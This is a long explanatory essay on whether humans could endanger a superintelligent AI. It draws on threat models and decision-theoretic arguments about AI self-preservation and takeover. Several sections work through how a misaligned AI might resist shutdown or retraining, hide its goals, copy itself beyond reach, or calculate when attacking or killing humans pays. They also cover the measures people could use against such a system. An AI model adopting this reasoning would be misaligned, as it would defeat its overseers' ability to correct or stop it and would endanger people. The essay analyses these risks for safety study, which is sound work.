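# Could humans be dangerous to a superintelligent AI? The arguments about threat, mutual safety, and creators and created

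## What would it mean for humans to be dangerous to a superintelligent AI?

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, including strategy and technology. Most writing about such systems is about whether they could harm people. Whether people could harm them gets less attention, although many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI depend on an unstated answer to that question. A superintelligent AI may have a reason to disable humans first if they could stop it from achieving its goals, but if they could not, it is hard to see how they would make it bargain.

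The definition sets a high bar. Researchers often use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for systems about as intelligent as humans and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for systems beyond that. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms this way, so a system only slightly better than people would count as ASI.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein say that an AI has a goal when its actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others. They use the word without claiming that the AI is conscious or has feelings, and "wants" and "expects" can be understood the same way.

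A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. This can happen because developers shape a modern system's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour during training, and the system may learn a goal that fits the rewards but not the intention. Salib and Goldstein describe a case from OpenAI, where researchers rewarded a system for hitting balloons along the course of a boat-racing video game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same balloons repeatedly, and never finished the race.

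Misalignment comes in degrees, and it need not involve hostility. An indifferent AI is a misaligned AI that gives human welfare no weight, for or against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the examples of a system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so high intelligence alone would not make such a system care about people. This argument is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones developers are likely to build.

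### Danger as an expected loss

Humans are dangerous to an AI to the extent that what they might do reduces how far it expects to achieve its goals. This is because an AI may feel no pain and may not mind ceasing to exist, but it can still lose progress towards its goals.

Humans could most obviously endanger a superintelligent AI by shutting it down. Salib and Goldstein call this an "attack", and they also count retraining and total control as attacks, since an AI that must work entirely for someone else's ends achieves about as little of its own goals as one that is shut down. This definition is very wide. It includes a software company's routine replacement of an old version, done without ill will, if that version is a misaligned AI with plans of its own.

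It helps to split the danger into parts. Take one thing humans might do, such as cutting the power to a data centre. The danger it poses is roughly

$$D = a \times w \times L$$

where $a$ is the chance that humans are able to do it, $w$ is the chance that they would do it if they were able, and $L$ is the share of its expected achievement that the AI would lose if they did. The last term measures how exposed the AI is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $a$ is one half and $w$ is one fifth, so that the AI faces a one-in-ten chance of the power cut. If it runs only in that building, it loses everything, and its expected loss is 10%. If copies elsewhere can carry on nine tenths of the work, the expected loss is 1%, although humans are exactly as able and as willing as before.

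Because the terms multiply, a value near zero for any one of them makes the danger small. Two people can therefore disagree about whether humans threaten a superintelligence when one is considering the weapons and switches that humans control ($a$) and the other is considering backups ($L$). An AI could also reduce the danger to itself without hurting anybody, either by spreading copies of itself or by seeming harmless, which would lower $w$. Bengio and colleagues think it would be rational for an AI weaker than humans to hide its goals for this reason.

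Humans would be very willing to shut down an AI if Salib and Goldstein are right about the incentives. Under present law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or alter it at will. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to that owner than one at 80%, so even partial misalignment gives the company a reason to replace it. If the system resisted, Salib and Goldstein expect governments to side with the company. Not everyone would want the AI shut down, though. Bengio and colleagues point out that some people might deliberately give an AI a goal of self-preservation, out of empathy or because they want a more human-like companion, and that a few would be happy to see AI replace humanity.

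All this concerns what the AI expects, which can differ from what is true. An AI that could not reason about other agents' choices would not foresee that people had reasons to turn it off, so humans might be a serious danger to it without giving it any motive to act against them. But a superintelligent AI is by definition good at strategy, so it would probably recognize the danger and have that motive.

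### Why shutdown is a loss to something that does not fear death

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), described several "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI of any design will show unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the same material, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so futures in which it is off score very low by its own goal. A system that picks whichever actions lead to high-scoring futures will therefore pick actions that keep it running, even if it feels no fear. Omohundro later reduced the argument to one sentence, and reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained it to his friends.

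*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, extends the chess robot example. A roboticist reassures nervous onlookers that he can always unplug the machine. If the robot believes he will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently, and a goal concerned only with chess gives it no reason not to murder him. This argument assumes that the robot expects the roboticist to persist, which is the $w$ term again, and that its goal includes nothing besides chess. An AI that gave human life even moderate weight would have a reason not to kill him, to weigh against the games it would miss if unplugged.

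Bostrom argued more generally that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, because those things are useful for almost any final goal. These are instrumental goals, which the agent wants as means. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like the ones people feel. Most people file their tax returns, he observed, because failing to would get in the way of other things they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

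Survival is one such means only if the agent's final goal extends into the future and the agent can help achieve it by continuing to exist. An AI whose only task ends on Friday loses nothing if its owner turns it off on Saturday. Bostrom claimed only that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would care about it "to some degree" in a fairly wide range of circumstances.

Retraining fits the same pattern. Suppose developers retrain the sand-counting AI to calculate pi. The machine still runs, perhaps better than before, but the sand no longer gets counted. By the AI's original goal, that is about as bad as shutdown. Bostrom thought that for software the reason to keep one's goals is in a sense more basic than the reason to survive, because a program can make exact duplicates of itself. Losing one copy may barely hinder the AI's goal, but changing the goals of every copy could defeat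 it almost entirely. He allowed exceptions, including an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will deal with it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test how general these reasons are, assuming that an agent's basic desires are random. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that preserve the agent's desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. This gives the claim about retraining some formal support, but it does not establish how much an AI would give up or risk to avoid retraining. The instrumental argument gives an AI a reason to count human interference as a loss. Whether that reason outweighs the harm it would risk by fighting depends on how strong each side is.

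### Three levels of power

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by their strength relative to humans. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, however much its interests conflict with theirs. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. Moderate-power AI falls between these two, in a wide range around human-level ability. Open conflict with humans would be a gamble for an AI in this range, which might escape human control or lose everything in the attempt.

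They write that high-power systems may need nothing from humans and may face no risk from attacking them. In the terms above, $D$ is close to zero. This condition is hard to meet, because an AI would have to be confident of winning with negligible risk to itself and little loss, and it would have to act so fast that people facing defeat had no time to wreck the resources it wanted.

Superintelligence does not guarantee the means to act on the world, which Bengio and colleagues call "affordances". A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but unable to move anything. A superintelligent AI confined to a sealed computer would have few affordances, though it could still influence the people who operate it.

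Salib and Goldstein also hold that some superintelligent systems would fall short of high power, but for a different reason. Even an AI better than humans at every task might gain by leaving some work to them and saving its scarce resources for what it does best, an effect that economists call comparative advantage. But humans can be useful to an AI without being dangerous to it, since an AI certain of winning a war against humanity could still prefer to hire people. Later in the article, Salib and Goldstein require that a high-power AI have nothing significant to lose from conflict and nothing to gain from trade. An AI could easily meet only one of these conditions.

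How dangerous humans are to an AI also depends on how much it relies on them. An AI runs on chips and electricity, and for now people make the chips, run the power stations and repair the servers. An AI that still relies on human industry would damage itself by destroying its workforce, and people could hurt it by stopping work. An AI with capable robots and its own supply chain would face neither risk. Dependence gives the AI a reason to keep people working, but not a reason to leave them free. Bengio and colleagues note that a rogue AI that still needed human labour could pay for it, or covertly influence political leaders and public opinion.

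In 2026, developers still decide which of their models run and who may use them. OpenAI announced in January that it was retiring GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, and in April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Salib and Goldstein cite both decisions and classify current systems as low-power, though a model is easier to turn off when it runs on the company's own computers.

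### Some game theory, and the puzzle

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players here are humans and AIs, and each player's payoff is how well an outcome serves its goals. A dominant strategy is a choice that does better than the alternatives whatever the other side does. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain and driving on the right is one in France, but neither is a dominant strategy, because the best side to drive on depends on which side everybody else uses.

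An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, attack is dominant, meaning that each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, though both would have gained from peace. An assurance game is more hopeful because each side prefers peace if it trusts the other to keep it, and attacks only if it does not. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, and which one results depends on trust. When trust is low, one side may be tempted into a first strike, an attack made to remove a threat before the other side can act on it. Promises may not help, because a promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

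Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. They think present law puts the two in a prisoner's dilemma, though this conclusion depends on the payoffs they assume. Treating all of humanity as one player is a simplification borrowed from the study of war between states. They consider the simplification more realistic for AIs, since a million copies that share a goal and can coordinate behave much like a single agent.

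Humans might endanger a superintelligent AI by shutting it down, retraining it, or building a second superintelligence to compete with it (the rival-AI argument). The greater the danger, the more the AI stands to gain by removing it. Bengio and colleagues reason that a self-preserving AI might find it rational to end its dependence on humans and then make sure they could never disable it. In the extreme case, they argue, eliminating humans would guarantee that they posed no further threat.

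If humans are harmless to the AI, that motive disappears, and so does their leverage. Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements between human groups tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and they expect a deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until it is able to take over. Salib and Goldstein are much more hopeful about cooperation in general, but they accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI could attack with trivial losses and would gain almost nothing from trade.

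Humans' power to harm a superintelligent AI seems to give the AI a reason both to disable them and to negotiate with them. Without that power, humans would have nothing to bargain with.

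## What could humans do to harm an AI far more capable than they are?

At present, the company that runs an AI can easily switch it off. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and software that runs it on specialized chips, so stopping the software stops the model. But the company has to stop it everywhere it is running. In an article on killing a rogue AI, Vox pointed out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and that an AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself onto any other servers it could reach.

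Once the AI had copied its weights, people could stop it only by deleting every copy or depriving every copy of chips and power. A copy on a forgotten disk does nothing, but anyone with enough chips, including another copy of the AI, could start it again.

Retraining is even more limited, because developers can retrain only the copies they hold. Suppose one copy of the sand-counting AI escapes and the company retrains all the others to calculate pi. The escaped copy keeps counting sand, but the other copies no longer share its goal. Some may even become its opponents, since they are as clever as it is and the company can use them to look for it.

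People could also attack what the AI runs on. If they cut the power to a data centre, everything inside stops once the backup generators run out of fuel. If they cut only the data centre's network connection, the AI there keeps running but can't reach its other copies or the outside world. Withholding new chips stops the AI from adding hardware, but this works more slowly because the AI keeps the chips it has until they fail.

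Cutting power or connections works only if people know which buildings the AI is in. An article in The Spectator about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that a machine that still had to trick, bribe or frighten people would still be vulnerable, because they could shut it down. The article adds that they couldn't do this if the machine had copied itself everywhere.

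### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic measures a government might take against copies of an AI that it cannot find. He chose measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world or was about to, that it threatened people on a catastrophic scale, and that it could keep itself running without human maintainers.

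Humans could explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires on the ground and can burn out the electronics attached to them. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage this would do without trying it. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a metal-sided building with no windows weakens it tenfold. The strongest effects also cover a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

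Even if the weapons worked, other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck the power grids and computers that people depend on, including in the rest of the fight. Vermeer therefore says the measure makes sense only if it would hurt the AI more than humanity. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover before people did.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but its designers built it with so many alternative routes that no one country could easily close it. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet. But there are more than a thousand of those places, as well as private cables and satellite links. Some of the systems a government might disable exist mainly for human convenience, such as the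 directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. A capable AI could use the number directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to organize the search.

The last measure is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" systems that would track down its copies and delete them. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other measures, though they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer system strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could no longer control it. But it could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge computing power from machines it had broken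 into.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and focus mainly on preventing one. He calls his study preliminary, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects to work better than a nuclear pulse where people can identify the targets. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already escaped and can look after itself. We can infer little from it about how much people could do to an AI earlier.

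Vermeer was also asking whether people could defeat the AI, but they could endanger it without defeating it. If a pulse destroyed a third of the machines an AI ran on, people would not have stopped it, but it would have lost a third of its computing power.

However, people would hesitate to use measures this damaging, which lowers $w$, the chance that they would act. But $w$ isn't zero, and governments would probably think about such cases in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

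### What an AI still needs people for

People could also harm an AI by stopping the work it depends on. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), data centres and power grids need the constant work of electricians, utility crews, air-conditioning technicians and construction labourers. After a data centre is built, cooling systems break down, transformers fail and chips wear out. The replacements come from factories that also need workers and suppliers.

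AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, considered a scenario in which an AI kills everyone on Earth at the same moment. In a society like today's, the power stations would soon stop, which would shut down the AI.

To be safe from this, an AI would have to be self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss this idea in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* They call AI systems self-sufficient if the systems could keep increasing their numbers after every human had died. Such systems would need robots or other machines to run the power stations, repair whatever broke, mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make the silicon into chips. They would also have to make and repair the robots.

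Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens within 20 years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. These are personal judgements, and Lee says it is hard to put a number on his.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the software that controls them. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply the right amount of force. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot isn't much use if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. He estimates that even after someone built a good prototype, it would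 take 10 to 20 years to produce a hundred million or more cheap, easily repaired robots.

Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left all the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that aren't in any book. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that very capable systems might work it out by reading, experimenting and learning from their mistakes.

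Lee bases his caution partly on delivery robots and self-driving cars, which took much longer to spread than their early success suggested. That is good evidence about how fast people automate physical work, but weaker evidence about a superintelligent AI, which would by definition be better than people at designing robots and factories. It might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggests it could direct laboratory work leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out and says a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but he thinks developing such a different technology might take decades.

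Humans could lose their leverage well before AI became fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could rely on people who helped it willingly or under threat, and a strike by everyone else wouldn't hurt it much. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low while AI still needs people at all, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. Even if a robot in a Chilean mine can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

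An AI might also risk acting before its supply chain was complete. Existing chips would keep working for some time, and a power station's fuel would last longer if nobody else was using the electricity. The AI would have to weigh the chance that it couldn't build what it needed in time against the chance that humans would stop it if it waited, perhaps by building another AI.

### The rival-AI argument

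Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, asks why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them. His main answer is that it would want the resources they live on. But he thinks there is a further reason, which would apply even if humans on their own were no match for the AI. This is the rival-AI argument, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. People who have just built one superintelligence can probably build another.
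2. The second one could be a real problem for the first, even though its builders could not.
3. The first AI could protect itself by making everything it builds strong enough to withstand any rival, by watching people closely enough to stop them from building one, or by killing them.
4. Killing them is the easiest of these.
5. So an AI that gives human life no weight will kill them.

Soares defends the fourth step in a footnote. He argues that a monitoring system would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a rival while the people it watched did their best to evade it. He asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and thinks killing them sounds much easier.

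Yudkowsky and Soares are certain that humanity would lose a direct fight with a superintelligent AI. According to Lawfare, their book compares it to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But humans could still be dangerous to the AI if they could build another superintelligence to rival it.

Most of their case for expecting human extinction does not depend on the rival-AI argument. In the book's online supplement, under *Resources for Chapter 5*, they list two central points: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. On another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources and wipes people out in the process. Soares similarly told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die "as a side effect".

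Humans could plausibly build a second superintelligence if the first leaves human industry alone. They would still have the research, the trained engineers and perhaps older copies of the first AI, so the second should be easier to build. They would also have a strong motive, because a second AI might be their only hope of defeating the first.

But they would need a great many advanced chips, which very few factories can make. An AI that controlled those factories and the large data centres could make a rival very hard to build, and it wouldn't have to watch everybody or kill anybody to do so. If Lee is right about unwritten knowledge, people might need decades to rebuild the industry. The third step leaves out this way of preventing a rival. Soares could reply that people might find a way to build a superintelligence with much less computing power, or hide some of the chips they already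 have. Both are real possibilities, but the danger they pose is smaller and slower to develop than the argument suggests.

The second step depends on how far ahead the first AI is. A superintelligence is better than people at designing AI, so it would probably keep improving itself while they built a rival, and the rival might be too weak to defeat it by the time they finished. Even a rival that could never win might harm the first AI by taking some territory or forcing it to divert resources to defence.

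The argument also seems to assume that there is only one superintelligence at first. A commenter on Soares's post thought this unlikely. If several already existed, each would have rivals whatever happened to humanity, and killing all humans would remove only one possible source of new rivals. People might matter more in other ways, such as by giving one AI chips or workers to use against the others.

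### What it would cost to guard humans

At the fourth step, the disagreement becomes quantitative. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that Soares should discuss the question in numbers. Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilization, meaning the one AI systems would build after taking over, could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being "seriously inconvenienced" by humanity.

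Another commenter suggested that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. The guards could also look after the place where people lived and control the technology there. The commenter thought they would use little energy compared with human bodies, and that the AI wouldn't have to invent anything new, since it would already be using equally secure machines everywhere else.

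A rough calculation supports this, at least for an AI that has expanded beyond the Earth. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8.3 billion people use about 0.8 trillion watts. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts. An AI that captured most of that output could use over 400 times as much power on guards as human bodies use and still stay within Christiano's trillionth.

Suppose, for illustration, that if the AI leaves people unguarded, there is a 1% chance that they will build a rival, and that it would lose half its resources if they did. Its expected loss is then 0.5% of its resources. Guarding people takes a trillionth of its resources and cuts the chance of a rival to one in a billion. Suppose also, for simplicity, that killing everybody takes no resources and removes the danger completely.

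| What the AI does | Cost of doing it | Chance of a rival | Expected loss, as a share of its resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves humans unguarded | Nothing | 1% | 0.5% |
| Guards them | One trillionth | One in a billion | About half a billionth |
| Kills them | Nothing | None | Whatever living humans were worth to it |

The loss from guarding comes from adding its cost to the danger that remains:

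$$10^{-12} + (10^{-9} \times 0.5) \approx 5 \times 10^{-10}$$

If the only alternative is to leave people unguarded, killing them saves the AI 0.5% of everything it has, which is a lot. But if it can guard them, killing them saves only about half a billionth. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, so half a billionth would be about $50,000 a year for all of humanity. An AI that can guard people would gain by killing them only if it valued them, for any reason, at less than about half a billionth of its own resources.

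More generally, let $c$ be the cost of guarding people, $q$ the chance that they build a rival anyway, and $L$ the share of its resources that the AI would lose to the rival. Let $k$ be the cost of killing them, including any risk that the attempt goes wrong, and $v$ the value of living humans to the AI. Killing is better for the AI than guarding when

$$k + v < c + qL$$

In effect, Soares argues in his footnote that $c$ and $q$ are large compared with $k$, because guarding people well is hard and killing them is easy. He also thinks $v$ is zero or close to it for an indifferent AI. People might be worth something as trading partners, but he expects that a sufficiently capable AI could take them apart and build better partners, or machines it wouldn't have to pay.

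Christiano thinks that $c$ and $q$ are tiny for a powerful AI. Even so, an AI with no concern for people might not spare them. If $k$ and $v$ are both exactly zero, killing people is still the better option for the AI, by half a billionth. But an incentive that small is easy to outweigh, and Christiano argues that even a very slight preference about whether people lived would be enough. Soares's reply didn't address what guarding people would require. He said he hadn't thought much about the subject, and that his post was meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do.

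Perhaps no AI could be sure that a risk was as low as one in a billion. If all the guards ran the same software, one undiscovered flaw could affect every one of them. If the AI thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that people could use to build their rival, guarding them would mean giving up about half a millionth of its resources, a thousand times more than in the example.

But the same doubt applies to killing people. If an attempt to kill everyone gave the AI even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, that risk would be about twice as bad for it as guarding them in the original example. Nobody can estimate chances this small, so the rival-AI argument gives a very powerful AI only a slight incentive, and it is unclear whether that incentive favors killing people or guarding them. The argument is much stronger for an AI that cannot yet guard people using few resources.

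### Why the danger is greatest before the AI is secure

An AI that had only just escaped human control would not have the Sun's energy available. Humanity currently uses about 20 trillion watts. Guards that needed as much energy as all human bodies would take about 4% of that, and the AI might control only a small part of humanity's energy supply. The guards would also be less reliable, because the AI might have few robots, and people would still control most of the world's factories and weapons.

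In his reply to Soares, Christiano accepts that killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, and says this is especially plausible for weak AI. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or might be unable to make sure people weren't a threat without killing them. He thought an AI takeover was about as likely as not to involve billions of deaths.

An AI at this stage would also be the most likely to need human workers, which gives it a strong reason not to kill them. Suppose people have a 20% chance of shutting the AI down or replacing it, in which case it would lose everything. Suppose also that killing everyone while the AI still depends on human industry carries a 30% risk of ruin. If guarding people takes 2% of the AI's resources and halves the danger from them, its expected loss is about 12%, so guarding them is better than either killing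 them or doing nothing.

Now suppose the AI builds enough robots to cut that risk to 5%, while people remain as dangerous as before. Killing people is then its best option by about seven percentage points.

Caring slightly about people would be unlikely to change this AI's decision. Suppose it valued living humans at a thousandth of its resources. In the earlier example, where guards were reliable and took few resources, that would be about two million times the value needed for it to spare them. Here it would add only a tenth of a percentage point to what the AI would lose by killing them, far too little to change the result. For people to be safe at this stage, an AI would have to care about them a good deal or have some other way of protecting itself.

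On these assumptions, the worst period comes after an AI can survive without people but before it can reliably contain them. Soares and Christiano disagree partly about how long this period would last. Soares suspects that they disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain an advantage so decisive that any conflict is short. If gaining that advantage took only a few weeks, people would probably not have time to build a rival AI, so the first AI would have little reason to kill them to prevent one, though it might still face the risk that they would shut it down. If it took years, people might well have time to build a rival, and the AI would face both risks.

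## Would an AI that had something to fear from humans attack first?

People might shut down an AI that could survive without them but could not yet contain them. That risk gives the AI a motive to attack. But an attack has drawbacks too, and people might be less likely to shut down an AI that left them alone. The simplest way to weigh these considerations is to start with an AI that treats human behaviour as a fixed risk, as a farmer treats the weather, and to bring in human choices afterwards.

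### An AI deciding alone

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a model of this kind. It is a single-author preprint, but its main formulas are simple enough to check by hand.

Time passes in equal steps. In each step that the AI runs, it earns a reward $r$, measured by its own goal, and there is a chance $p$ that people shut it down for good, after which it earns nothing. The AI can accept that risk, or it can attack once, at a loss of $C$, and remove the danger permanently.

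The AI also values later rewards less than earlier ones. Its discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward in the next step counts compared with the same reward now. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now, and receiving $r$ at every step forever is worth $100r$.

If the AI cooperates, its chance of still running after $t$ steps is $(1-p)^t$, so it can expect

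$$V_{\text{cooperate}} = r + \gamma(1-p)r + \gamma^2(1-p)^2r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

If it attacks, it pays $C$ and gives up the present step's reward, but then earns $r$ in every later step:

$$V_{\text{attack}} = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

Saklakov's main example has $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$. Cooperating is then worth about $50.25r$ and attacking $99r - C$, so attacking is better if $C$ is less than about $48.75r$. That is nearly half of what the AI could earn if nobody ever threatened it. The 1% risk has such a large effect because the AI faces it at every step, so people are certain to shut it down eventually.

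The motive weakens quickly as humans become less dangerous. If the risk per step falls to 0.1%, the AI would give up only about $8r$ in reward to remove it. At 0.01%, attacking is not worthwhile even if the AI loses only one step's reward by doing it, because the danger would reduce its expected reward by slightly less than that.

Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds. If it instead succeeds half the time, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, then at a 1% risk of shutdown attacking is worth $49.5r - C$. That is less than the $50.25r$ from not attacking, even if $C$ is zero. This calculation and the last column of the table, which extends it to other levels of risk, are additions to Saklakov's model. The discount factor is 0.99 throughout.

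| Chance of shutdown in each step | Value of cooperating | Most the AI would pay for an attack certain to succeed | Chance of success above which a free attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1r$ | $98r$ | 1% |
| 10% | $9.2r$ | $89.8r$ | 9% |
| 1% | $50.25r$ | $48.75r$ | 51% |
| 0.1% | $91r$ | $8r$ | 92% |
| 0.01% | $99r$ | It would not attack | It never pays |

An AI that expects people to shut it down in the next step would gamble on an attack with barely more than a 1% chance of success, since it has almost nothing to lose. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that an AI that knew a new version was about to replace it might feel pressure to act at once, even if it was unsure its plan would work.

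Human strength can therefore either discourage or encourage an attack. An attack is less likely to succeed if people are good at defending themselves, but the AI has less to gain by cooperating if they are likely to shut it down anyway. On these numbers, people are safest when they could probably defeat the AI but are very unlikely to shut it down without provocation, and in most danger when they are weak and about to shut it down.

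The results also depend on how patient the AI is. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the AI would give up almost $90r$ to remove a risk of 0.01%, which was too small to act on before. As $\gamma$ gets closer to 1, even a tiny risk can justify giving up a lot to attack.

It is hard to know which of these numbers are realistic, partly because the model doesn't specify how long a step lasts. If a step is a day, a 1% risk per step gives people a 97% chance of shutting the AI down within a year, and an AI with $\gamma = 0.99$ values rewards ten weeks away half as much as rewards today. If a step is a year, the same numbers mean that the threat is mild and the AI is very patient. The model helps us see how the risks trade off, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

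### Waiting, hiding and other alternatives

In Saklakov's model, the AI should attack immediately or never, because nothing gets better if it waits. He notes that this would change if the AI were becoming more capable. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning now but will have a 95% chance in 20 steps, and that fighting does not itself reduce its payoff. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step, people have an 18% chance of shutting it down before then. Waiting to attack is still worth about $80r$, compared with $49.5r$ for attacking now and $50.25r$ for never attacking.

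An AI with a strong motive to attack might behave peacefully for a long time. People who understood this would have a reason to shut it down while they still could, which would make waiting riskier for the AI.

Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI with enough ability and patience will turn to confrontation by default. He relies partly on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues that, for most goals in a broad class of situations, the best strategy avoids shutdown. But an AI could avoid shutdown without attacking people. In Saklakov's model, attacking is the only way to become safe, whereas a real AI might also be able to copy itself to a server in another country or make itself too useful to turn off. It would have to compare an attack with these easier options. Saklakov's formulas also include many cases in which a misaligned AI does better by cooperating.

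He contrasts misaligned AI with aligned AI, which he represents by making $C$ so large that an attack could never be worthwhile. But a smaller $C$ can also keep both sides at peace, and the less people threaten an AI, the less it has to care about them. When the risk of shutdown is 0.1%, an AI would leave people alone if it disliked harming them about as much as losing eight steps' reward. When the risk is 1%, it would have to dislike harming them about six times as much.

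### An AI that puts survival first

Most of the reasons for survival discussed so far are instrumental, so an AI would weigh survival against the other things that serve its goal. But Bengio and colleagues, who argue that an AI might eliminate humans to make itself safe, are especially worried about one with a strong goal of self-preservation. They describe how training could produce such a goal. Developers train AI systems to imitate human writing, and the systems may pick up human instincts for self-preservation. Developers also train them with rewards, and a sufficiently capable AI might take control of whatever issues the rewards and give itself the maximum reward. To keep the rewards coming, it would then have to stop people from taking back control. Bengio and colleagues say that this is the best strategy for getting reward, if the AI can carry it out.

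If an AI cared only about surviving as long as possible, small risks would matter a great deal. In Saklakov's model, a constant risk of shutdown at each step, however small, makes eventual shutdown certain. An attack with any chance of success would give the AI some chance of surviving forever.

But the risk might not stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1% and halves in every step, because people come to trust the AI or find it harder to do without. The chance that they ever shut it down is then about 2%, so an attack would improve the AI's chances of survival only if it were more than 98% likely to succeed. Even an AI that wanted only to survive could therefore have a good reason to leave people alone, unless it was almost certain of winning or thought they would always be a danger.

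Bengio and colleagues think two such enemies could live in peace as long as each could destroy the other. They expect this peace to fail once one side is almost certain to win, so they want developers not to build superintelligent agents without first finding a way to make them safe. Their argument is strongest for an AI that is far ahead of humans. If the AI might lose, its desire to survive is a reason to avoid a fight as well as a reason to attack first.

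### What happens when humans can attack too

People decide whether to shut an AI down, and they may base that decision partly on a guess about what it will do. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side chooses whether to attack without seeing the other's choice.

They think property law makes humans likely to attack. A company that owns an AI owns all of its time and earnings, so a misaligned AI has no time for its own goal and no money to pay for computing. Anything it does for itself is a loss to the company, so the company gains by replacing it. The company also bears only a small part of the risk if the AI fights back. An AI that expected governments and other people to help the company might attack them too, so one company's decision could endanger everybody.

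In their view, threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose.

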